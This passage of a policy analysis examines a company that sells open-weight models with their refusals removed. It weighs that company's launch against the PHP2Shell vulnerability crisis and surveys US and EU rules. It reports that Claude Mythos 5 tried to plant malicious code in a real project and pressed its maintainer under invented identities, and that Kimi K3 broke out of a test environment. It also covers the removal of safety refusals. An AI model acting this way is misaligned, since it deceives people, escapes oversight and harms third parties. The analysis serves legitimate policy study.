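By 26 October the new model was available through LiteLLM, so businesses that already used this software could add Abliteration without writing their own connection. Abliteration had marked its first large model as deprecated but still served it to existing customers. LiteLLM's page recommends the August flagship for new text work, so the cheaper model did not replace it.

Abliteration also had competition. By late October, a service that routes requests between hosts was offering altered versions of the same DeepSeek update from several independent providers, along with altered versions of GLM-5.3. Some hosts of the DeepSeek model accept only text. If one host is unavailable, the service can send the request to another. This competition will probably push the premium down. It also makes closing a suspicious account less effective, because the user can take the same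 request to another host.

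## The PHP flaws and the criticism of the timing

Abliterated Large Flash went on sale two days after PHP's developers released an emergency patch for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. Whether the timing was bad depends on how many servers had the flaws, how hard the flaws were to exploit, and whether the model could help anyone exploit them.

### Two flaws and a leak

PHP programs run on a web server and build the pages that visitors see. According to the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026), both flaws could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. In one, PHP runs out of memory partway through a request and may then treat half-finished data as complete. In the other, PHP keeps using data from an earlier request after freeing the memory that held it. Because the flaws are in PHP itself, a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

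PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that they did not at first think it urgent and could not settle on a fix that would keep third-party extensions working. The PHP Foundation, which funds PHP's development, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It later called the delay a "structural failure", according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

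Calif, a small California security firm, began examining PHP on 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) says that a Calif researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found an exploitable flaw on 11 August, and that OpenAI's own researchers found it the same day. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, reported the flaws independently. The PHP team and its partners spent two months preparing a fix in secret and planned to release it on 22 October.

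The first event was a leak of information about the PHP flaws. The table combines the PHP Foundation's account, as given in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with Amazon's observations, as quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
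| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of an exploit at work; copies outlive the original |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several demonstration exploits |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, ships repaired software more than six hours early |
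| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day ahead of plan |
| 23 October | Abliteration launches its cheaper model |

The US National Security Agency told organisations to patch immediately or disconnect vulnerable systems, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). France took down local government websites, and the Netherlands took down its national digital identity service. The St. Louis Fed closed its public database of economic statistics. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site carrying its advice on the flaws. Most of these closures were precautions.

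Wright attributes the name "Black October" to cybersecurity experts. The name has since spread beyond PHP, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 10 Cyber-Attacks of 2026* (2026) uses it for a longer series of incidents, including tampering with supermarket refrigerators across Europe and a record theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

### How many servers were vulnerable

Estimates of how many PHP systems were exposed differ more than twentyfold. The Free Press Journal's *'Internet Is Going Into Lockdown'* cites one security firm's count of 2.24 million PHP hosts and another's of 22.6 million potentially exposed instances. Censys, a company that scans the internet, put the figure above 50 million, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). The firms were probably counting different things, since one machine can host hundreds of sites.

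Patching was slow by some measures and fairly quick by others. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that on 30 October Censys still found 29.6 million vulnerable services, while 12.4 million, about 30 percent of the total, had moved to a safe version since the patches came out. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, Wiz saw vulnerable machines in its own data fall by about 67 percent in the first week. Wiz's data may come mostly from organisations that pay for security help, which would explain some of the gap. Censys' figure is also a high estimate, because it relies on the version number a server reports, and some suppliers fix the flaw without changing that number.

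About 24 million of the services Censys counted ran PHP 8.1 or older, which no longer get regular updates. The PHP team made an exception and published fixes for three of these old versions, but only as source code that someone has to build and install. Many of these servers will probably stay vulnerable for years.

### The race between patch and attack

A security patch reveals where a flaw is, because anyone can compare the repaired program with the previous version and see which lines changed. Few people know enough to exploit the flaw before the patch is published, but after that a server is in danger until its owner installs the patch. The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard because Chainguard's early release gave attackers six hours to study the patch before most server owners could get it.

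AI helps attackers use that time. Wiz said its team had used frontier models to build working exploits for several applications within hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained*. UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP* summarises remarks by Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, who said that publicly demonstrated techniques now reach attackers' toolkits within hours or days, down from one or two months. But he also said that attackers have historically used only 5 or 6 percent of known flaws, and that there was no sign of this share rising.

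Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, reported thousands of attempted attacks on PHP in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by that night. Successful attacks were much rarer. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Three weeks after the patch, security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro of only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

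An exploit for the PHP flaws has to match how the target arranges its memory, which varies with the PHP build, the settings and the software around it. An exploit that works on one server therefore usually fails on the next. One administrator tested this by leaving a Bitcoin key on a vulnerable server and inviting the public to take it. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* reports that one of many competitors succeeded after about 19 hours, by which time donations had raised the prize from about $500 to $2,000.

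The confirmed victims were mostly network devices. On 26 October the security firm Dream reported that attackers had taken full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. A firewall's administration page can run on PHP, which many people do not realise. Such devices are attractive targets because many run identical software, so one carefully built exploit can work on all of them. According to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), the attackers chose 240 targets out of about 19,000 devices.

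The second campaign was more destructive. From 30 October, attackers broke into unpatched Check Point gateways at Israeli organisations, then ran a program that erased data on a server and left a political message, according to IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026). A patch had been available for about a week. Attackers can study a patch to work out the flaw it fixes, which endangers people who have not installed it, although these attackers may not have needed the patch to do so.

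AI may have played some part in the firewall attacks. The headline summary of The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted and the attacker as having suspected links to China. Dream, however, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' computers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

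OpenAI used the episode to propose a standard five-stage process for handling such flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). The software's maintainers and their partners first confirm the flaw and test a repair. They then warn organisations that need time to prepare, bring in governments, tell more people as the release approaches, and help users after the patch is out. The plan's weakness is that anyone who gets a warning can pass it on, and OpenAI acknowledges this by asking how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks. Somebody attacked Amazon's decoy four days before the PHP patch.

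The company also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, mainly for organisations with few resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. It expects the number of serious flaws that AI finds to rise sharply. On 19 November PHP released patches for another 18 flaws, seven of them critical, though they affect only unusual set-ups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

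### What the criticism assumes

Wright does not set out the argument against the launch step by step. The article describes the rush to patch, calls the new model cheaper and therefore more widely accessible, and observes that defenders might not be the only people interested in it. To show that the launch made a bad week more dangerous, the argument needs four premises:

1. Many systems were vulnerable.
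2. A cheaper model without refusals lets more people attack them.
3. Those people had nothing equivalent before.
4. Attackers gain more from the model than defenders do.

Many systems certainly were vulnerable, even on the lowest count. The other premises are harder to defend.

### Could the model exploit the flaws?

The best evidence comes from Hacktron, a security company that uses AI to find flaws. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, it gave five models a working exploit for one server and asked them to adapt it to another, a realistic copy of the software behind Wikipedia. This is easier than writing an exploit from the public warning.

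| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Broke in | 3 h 28 min | $100.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke in | 6 h 10 min | $131.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Succeeded on a local copy, failed on the target | Over 20 h | $26.39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4.15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $119.94 |

Abliteration built its October product on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and its August product on GLM-5.3. The DeepSeek model worked for more than 20 hours and read 26 million tokens, so it probably failed because it couldn't do the task rather than because it refused. If so, removing the refusals would not have helped. The August product seems to have been more useful for this attack, and it had been on sale for almost two months.

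The comparison covers only one target and seems to give each model a single run, and Hacktron doesn't say whether it used DeepSeek's 17 October update. An experienced attacker could also help a model that got stuck. Hacktron works with OpenAI, so it may have some interest in making frontier models look good, but an Anthropic model did best. The result is also consistent with the base model's score of zero on Anthropic's test of taking control of a program.

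The low cost doesn't support the premise either. At Abliteration's prices, without any discount for repeated input, the failed DeepSeek run would have cost about $27, so an attacker could afford three or four such runs for the price of the one successful Mythos run. Although extra runs help when a model succeeds occasionally, they are of little use when it cannot get past the first step.

The premise is more plausible for other kinds of attack. Hacktron rates DeepSeek V4.1 Flash close to frontier models on common web flaws, which are much easier to exploit than PHP2Shell. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, describes a separate test in which eight models looked for 15 known flaws in a small web application. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones only narrowly. In October 2026, attackers were also installing cryptocurrency miners on home Plex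 media servers whose owners had ignored a patch for two months. A cheap model that rarely refuses could be a real help with such attacks.

Incompetent attackers can also do some damage. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the exploits in circulation had clearly been written with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work. A failed attempt can still crash part of a server. Hacktron said other contestants crashed PHP on the Bitcoin server so often that its own attack never finished. A cheaper unrestricted model might produce more such failures, which would be a nuisance to website owners even if nobody got in.

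### What attackers already had

Models that did not refuse requests were already available before 23 October. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 of them on Hugging Face in July, all free. Other companies were also selling access to such models.

Criminals were also using ordinary Chinese models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The attacks came before, or nearly before, Abliteration's version could have had any effect, and they suggest that the refusals in DeepSeek's models were not much of an obstacle.

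The reply is that hosting removes the need for hardware and skill, so Abliteration can reach people who could not run a free copy. Some evidence suggests that such people are willing to pay. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* describes a Russian study of "hacker AI" sold on criminal marketplaces. The researchers examined the leaked code of one service and found an ordinary open-weight model with instructions to act as if it had no restrictions. The service mostly summarised public articles about security and lacked its advertised ability to write viruses that change their own form. Even so, about 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

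Anyone who pays for that has no good equivalent or does not know where to find one, so Abliteration would be a considerable improvement for them. But these customers are also the least likely to succeed against PHP2Shell, where the model itself failed. The hosting argument is a convincing general objection to selling such access without checks, but it would apply equally at any other time.

### Whether defenders gain as much

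Abliteration says defenders need to reproduce attacks, and the large companies' restrictions on their models give this argument some support. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on sensitive security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general version completed 1.5 percent of them, and the version for approved defenders completed 2 percent. A specialised model, available only in a more restricted tier, completed 95 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Security testers outside that tier therefore had good reason to look for another model.

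The same article quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who said Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models while dealing with an attack on the site. Goller thought OpenAI's tier for approved defenders closed that gap, though it could do so only for those already approved.

In the PHP emergency, however, most website owners only had to install an update or disconnect the server, not reproduce the attack. People whose software had PHP embedded in it did need to investigate. On 28 October the Dutch cybersecurity agency was tracking 757 products that might have the flaws, of which it had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354. A manufacturer might well want to try the attack on its own device to find out whether it was at risk. But if the October model could not adapt a working exploit for an attacker, it could not do so for the manufacturer either.

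The model can help both attackers and defenders with easier flaws, and it is hard to say which side gains more. An attacker needs only one unpatched server, while a defender has to find and repair every weakness. But many defenders can get a better model through a vetted programme, and OpenAI pays for some of them. The balance therefore depends on who uses Abliteration instead, which the company may not know because it does not check identities.

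### The date of the launch

The timing has an innocent explanation. Abliteration launched the model six days after DeepSeek's update, and it launched its August model three days after the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Judging only by these dates, the company seems to launch as soon as it can after a new base model appears. The PHP flaws were still secret when DeepSeek published the update.

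Abliteration could still have postponed the launch once the flaws became public on 20 October. Waiting a week would have done the company little harm, but the benefit would also have been small. Censys found that most of the vulnerable services had not moved to a safe version by 30 October. More than half were still unpatched on 19 November, when PHP released its next 18 fixes. Jason Clinton, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, wrote during the October emergency that things would get a lot worse before they got better. If he is right, a company that waited for a calm week might never launch.

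A critic who thinks nobody should sell such a model without checking customers may see that as the right outcome. But that is an objection to the product, and the PHP flaws add little to it. The evidence that 23 October was the worst possible time is weak, particularly since the model on sale that day seems to have been unable to exploit the flaws that made the week so bad.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

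On the day of the launch, Anthropic published an investigation into its model Claude Mythos 5. The model had been working on a cybersecurity challenge for the UK's AI Security Institute when it found a code repository belonging to real developers. It tried to insert malicious code, then wrote to the project's maintainer under several invented identities to press for the change. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

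Wright ends the article with this incident and concludes that if frontier models can commit cybercrime without human help, the world needs more safeguards and tighter limits on access. The incident is a stronger argument for more safeguards than for tighter limits on access. Customer checks and refusals are meant to stop a person who asks for something harmful. Here nobody had asked for an attack on a real project, and the customer was a government institute that would have passed any identity check. Keeping the model off the open internet would have prevented the attack, and close monitoring might have caught it sooner.

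The incident happened during a test that, according to Anthropic's report, ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and its internet access switched on. It therefore shows what a capable model may do when only its training restrains it. Abliteration's supporters could cite the incident as proof that companies with elaborate safeguards also cause harm, and they would be partly right, since Anthropic trained the model and the training did not stop it. But an abliterated model that a customer runs as an agent has even less to restrain it, because the alteration has removed part of that training.

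The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target belonged to a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Abliterated models can also recognise harm but fail to avoid it, but nobody had altered Mythos 5.

American and closed models aren't the only ones that stray outside tests. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the same British institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. It is unclear whether abliteration makes straying more likely. An altered model might stray more often because it has lost a reason to stop, or about as often because straying has little to do with refusal. The Mythos 5 incident doesn't answer this question because it involved no altered model.

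### No attack traced to the service

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced an attack to Abliteration's service. Such an attack would be very hard to trace, so this is not strong evidence of good behaviour.

The victim's records show what reached the server, but an exploit written by a model looks much like one written by a person. Dream had access to the attackers' own tools and still could not establish whether AI had written the exploit. An AI provider that keeps prompts can search them for the victim's address or fragments of the code. Abliteration does not keep prompts by default, so a suspect's requests would survive only if the suspect had saved them.

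Investigators would have so little to find that the public record would probably look the same whether criminals used the service often or never. The misuse of a comparable product, CyberStrikeAI, gives some reason to expect misuse here. CyberStrikeAI was a free tool that used AI to test systems for weaknesses. Its owner, ThreatBook, withdrew it on 26 November after attackers had used it in several campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Creator Shuts Down Open-Source AI Offensive Framework* reports that ThreatBook still offers a closed version only to companies it has verified and says it may cut off any that misuse it.

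Outsiders could also see CyberStrikeAI in use. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, found more than 4,200 servers running tools of this type in late November, 6 percent of them linked to CyberStrikeAI. It could not tell how many belonged to criminals. Abliteration's customers don't need to run their own servers, so this kind of scan would not find them.

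## Which rules apply, and what has been proposed

An attack made with Abliteration's help would be hard to trace, so rules that apply before any misuse matter more than penalties afterwards. As of December 2026, American law sets very few such rules for a company like Abliteration. Gizmodo reported in September that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. Federal law also doesn't seem to require a company to keep the safeguards that another developer built into a model.

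### Voluntary measures in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and it prohibits using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models.

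The exemption for open models came later, in the framework that officials drew up under the order. The White House has kept it private, and the government refused to release it in a public-records lawsuit, according to an account linked in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Fortune also reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the scheme would favour closed models that looked "government-approved".

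Exempting an open model after release makes some sense, because nobody can recall its weights. For the same reason, a test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, whose developer can still restrict it if the test missed something.

Abliteration keeps its altered weights private, so an official could argue that its products are closed models. They would probably still fall outside the framework, because their capabilities come from base models that lag behind the leading American models. The company could also decline to take part.

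On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for the results. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method.

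Abliteration has not signed the accord. Even if every developer signed, the accord would do little about the technique of abliteration, because a company can monitor a model on its own computers but not copies that others have downloaded.

### State laws and the size of the company

Enterprise DNA, a training company, counts 14 state-level sets of AI rules. The best known target the largest developers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in California, where Abliteration is based, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, also focuses on large developers.

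Abliteration almost certainly falls outside the California act, since it alters models that others have trained. Its October base model is probably far below the threshold anyway. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses at most about 16 billion weights at a time. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to train it on about

10²⁶ / (6 × 16 × 10⁹) ≈ 10¹⁵ tokens,

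or a thousand trillion. Developers that publish such figures usually report tens of trillions.

Some state laws have no size threshold, but they impose different requirements. A second California law requires anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use to publish a summary of its training data. Removing refusals arguably counts as a substantial modification, so this law may well apply to Abliteration. Publishing the summary wouldn't restrict what the model will answer, though. Texas forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the aim of encouraging violence, self-harm or crime. A prosecutor would have to prove that aim, and Abliteration says it wants to help defenders.

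### Crime and liability

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to break into a computer or damage it without authorisation. It applies both to an Abliteration customer and to someone running a downloaded model at home. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for such crimes. But writing an exploit, or selling a tool that can write one, is generally legal unless the person intends to help with a crime. Security testing depends on this work being legal.

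To convict Abliteration of aiding a customer's attack, prosecutors would have to show that it meant to help, not just that it knew some of its customers were probably criminals. The Supreme Court took a similar view in a civil case in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided trafficking by selling through dealers who supplied traffickers. Abliteration would be at much greater legal risk if it learned that a particular customer was attacking a hospital and kept serving that customer. Since it stores no prompts, it is less likely to find out. The law therefore gives a host some reason to know little about its customers, while a safety rule would encourage it to know more.

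Victims would also find it hard to sue Abliteration. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets them sue a hacker, but it expressly excludes claims over the negligent design of software. That leaves state product-liability law, under which a maker can owe compensation for harm caused by a defective product. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed.

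If an online shop sued Abliteration for sales lost after an intruder used one of its models to break in, the shop would have to show that the model made the attack possible, with no record of the intruder's requests. It would also have to persuade a court that a model is defective when it does what the seller advertised. Most states don't allow product-liability claims for purely financial losses, and Abliteration would argue that the intruder was the real cause. A person physically injured in an attack would have a better claim, particularly if the company could have foreseen that kind of misuse. California prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously.

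Federal consumer law does more to make Abliteration keep its promises than any of these measures does to make it operate safely. If the company secretly kept its customers' prompts, for example, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception.

### The European test for altered models

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, including American companies that offer them in the EU. Providers have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" also have to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Enterprise DNA reports that the EU gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

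Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that alters someone else's model becomes a provider only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. It treats 10²³ operations as the approximate minimum for a general-purpose model, so the lowest possible threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

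Anthropic's abliteration of GLM-5.3 gives an idea of how much computing Abliteration might have used. It took about 2,200 GPU-hours. A high-end chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even at full speed the total would be

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ operations.

This is about a quarter of the lowest possible threshold. The actual threshold for a model like GLM-5.3 is probably far higher, because its training must have used much more than the minimum. So neither Abliteration nor a hobbyist who alters a smaller model is a provider under the Commission's rough test.

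The result is awkward because the amount of computing is a reasonable guide to how much a company has added to a model but a poor guide to what it has removed. The Commission could reply that the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying question is whether systemic risk has changed significantly. A regulator could reasonably say it has if abliteration removes the main safeguard on a very capable model. Abliteration would argue that its models can do nothing their base models couldn't, and that others had already published altered copies. If the Commission won that argument, the company would have duties for the effects of its alteration, but not for all of Z.ai's training.

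European product-liability law may apply to the company more easily. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it counts as a manufacturer. The definition of a substantial modification depends on whether the change increases risk, not on how much computing power it took. An injured person would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and only individuals can claim compensation. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, so most hobbyists who share altered models would be exempt.

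### Proposals and whom they would reach

Most of the proposed remedies apply to companies. The table shows what each remedy could do about Abliteration and about a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

| Proposal | Abliteration | Person at home |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers at hosts | Would block some requests for every customer | No effect |
| Identity checks at hosts | Would deter or exclude some customers | No effect |
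| Removal of altered models from sharing sites | Little effect, since it alters models itself | Would make new copies harder to find |
| Removal-resistance tests before release | Could deny it future base models | Could deny them future models |
| Government tests of open models | No direct effect unless a rule follows | No direct effect |
| Federal limits on Chinese models | Could cost it government customers | No effect |

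**Classifiers and identity checks.** Andrew Yoon of CivAI predicts that people will use abliterated models for harm. The most direct way for hosts to address this is to screen requests and check customers. A host could block all requests for help growing pathogens, and ask for identification and a description of the work before allowing exploit development. Abliteration could do this without storing prompts.

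The main difficulty is commercial. Customers pay Abliteration several times the price of the unaltered model to avoid refusals, and a classifier would refuse them again whenever it blocked a request by mistake. A narrow classifier for a few extreme subjects would drive away few customers, but a broad one for cybersecurity could remove the reason to use the service. If only one company added such checks, it would also lose customers to hosts that did not, so a rule would work better if it covered all hosts, though customers could still switch to one in another country.

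A legal rule would also have to define which models it covers. If it applied only to abliterated models, it would miss fine-tuned ones and models that refused little to begin with. For instance, the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks. Basing the rule on what a hosted model can do and how readily it does it would make more sense, regardless of any changes to its weights.

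**Duties along the supply chain.** Tech Against Terrorism wants obligations to extend beyond developers to the other businesses between a published model and its user, including sharing sites and hosts. It singles out hosts as well placed to run proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. These limits matter because it is easier to justify investigating a firm that runs thousands of automated jobs than a student who asks a few questions.

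Sharing sites are the only part of this chain that a home user depends on. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, cited by WXXI News, platforms such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. An abliterated model doesn't fit that description well, because the person who altered it may have had no particular purpose. Takedowns also wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded. The developer of one popular automated tool for removing refusals told NPR about efforts to keep the tool available if platforms remove abliterated models. The developer argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

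**Tests before release.** Tech Against Terrorism also proposes that developers try to remove a frontier model's refusals before publishing its weights, and publish the test results. If the refusals are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, the developer might release it only to selected users, or not at all. This could affect the home user as much as Abliteration, since neither can alter unpublished weights.

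Nearly every developer that ran such a test would probably have to report that its refusals were removable, because existing defences fail against at least some attacks. The test would then change little unless the developer or a government had decided in advance what level of capability was too high to release with removable refusals. A good result would also go out of date as people found new methods of removal, and by then the weights would be public. Still, a company that published a failure could no longer present its refusals as protection after release.

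Anthropic ended its report on GLM-5.3 by asking governments to test the model's successors. Testing warns defenders and gives officials figures that don't come from a competitor. But the results can come late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 17 days after Abliteration started selling its altered version.

An earlier test would need the developer's cooperation. A pause like the two weeks before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights could give a government time to evaluate the model. But the United States cannot compel a Chinese company to take part, and the US framework exempts open models. A test alone also doesn't prevent anyone from publishing the weights.

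### Limits on Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. In the foreword, the two Republican chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They warn that people can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Z.ai (also called Zhipu) for a few thousand dollars.

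*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations, which include a standard for recording where a model came from, a systematic testing programme and an American initiative to build competitive open-weight models. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The government has already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in an order made public in October, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

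These measures would affect Abliteration because both of its large models are based on Chinese models. Its home page names defence and government contractors among its intended users, and they could no longer use the service on federal work. Other customers could keep using it. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts American companies' exports to Zhipu, not downloads of the weights it has published.

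The report's remedy for dependence on China could help Abliteration. If the United States produced open-weight models as good as the Chinese ones, people could remove the refusals from those too, and Abliteration could sell the modified models to the contractors it had lost.

Enforcement would be difficult because anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product. Bot Mutiny describes an example from the report in which Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot AI model, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original. Replacing such models can also be slow. DoorDash told the committees it might need up to six months to replace one embedded in a larger system, although it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

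Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* describes further obstacles to a complete ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a ban might conflict with the First Amendment's speech protections, because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security said it could harm start-ups that rely on them. Both preferred setting purchasing rules and publishing findings about security risks.

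Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, supports the proposal for an American alternative but finds the report vague about the security risks of using Chinese models. The report's warning that ordinary evaluations may miss some problems could apply to any AI system. The danger from a model that lacks refusals is easier to demonstrate, but it depends little on where the model was made.

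### The case for open weights

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter defending open-weight models, after reports that the Trump administration was considering banning the domestic use of Chinese ones. Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Huang argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices. He also argued that effective safeguards are easier to build when a broad community of researchers and developers can examine a model.

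Good evidence supports part of the safety argument. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by studying open-weight models, and most research on making refusals harder to remove also depends on such models. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, but outsiders can test Claude only in the ways Anthropic permits.

The argument is weaker for a model that is already public. Most server owners wanted the repair when researchers found the PHP flaws, even if many were slow to install it. If researchers find that a model's refusals are easy to remove, the developer can publish a more resistant version, but someone who wants a model without refusals will keep the old one. Outside scrutiny can therefore improve later models and warn defenders, but it can't repair the copies that worry people most. Huang's economic argument doesn't have this problem, because a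 hospital that runs a model on its own computers benefits whether or not other people misuse the same weights.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft rents out computers, and Hugging Face's business is sharing models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and cheap open ones take customers from them. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models. In August, 60 percent of the tokens in its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost 30 times as much per token. Uren also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight an idea from the House chairmen to let American developers of open models train legally on the output of frontier models.

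These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right. The companies also don't divide neatly over safety in general, since Nvidia and Meta signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Congress since April

In late April 2026, House members attended a demonstration of abliterated models by NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska. Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said afterwards that it was frightening how readily people could get such software on "kind of the black market". The software is openly available, and WNYC's copy of the NPR report points out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. Ogles later warned, in Outlook India's paraphrase, that Chinese models could spread with "stripped-out safety guardrails built in from the ground up". This confuses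 how a developer trains a model with the changes other people make to it after release.

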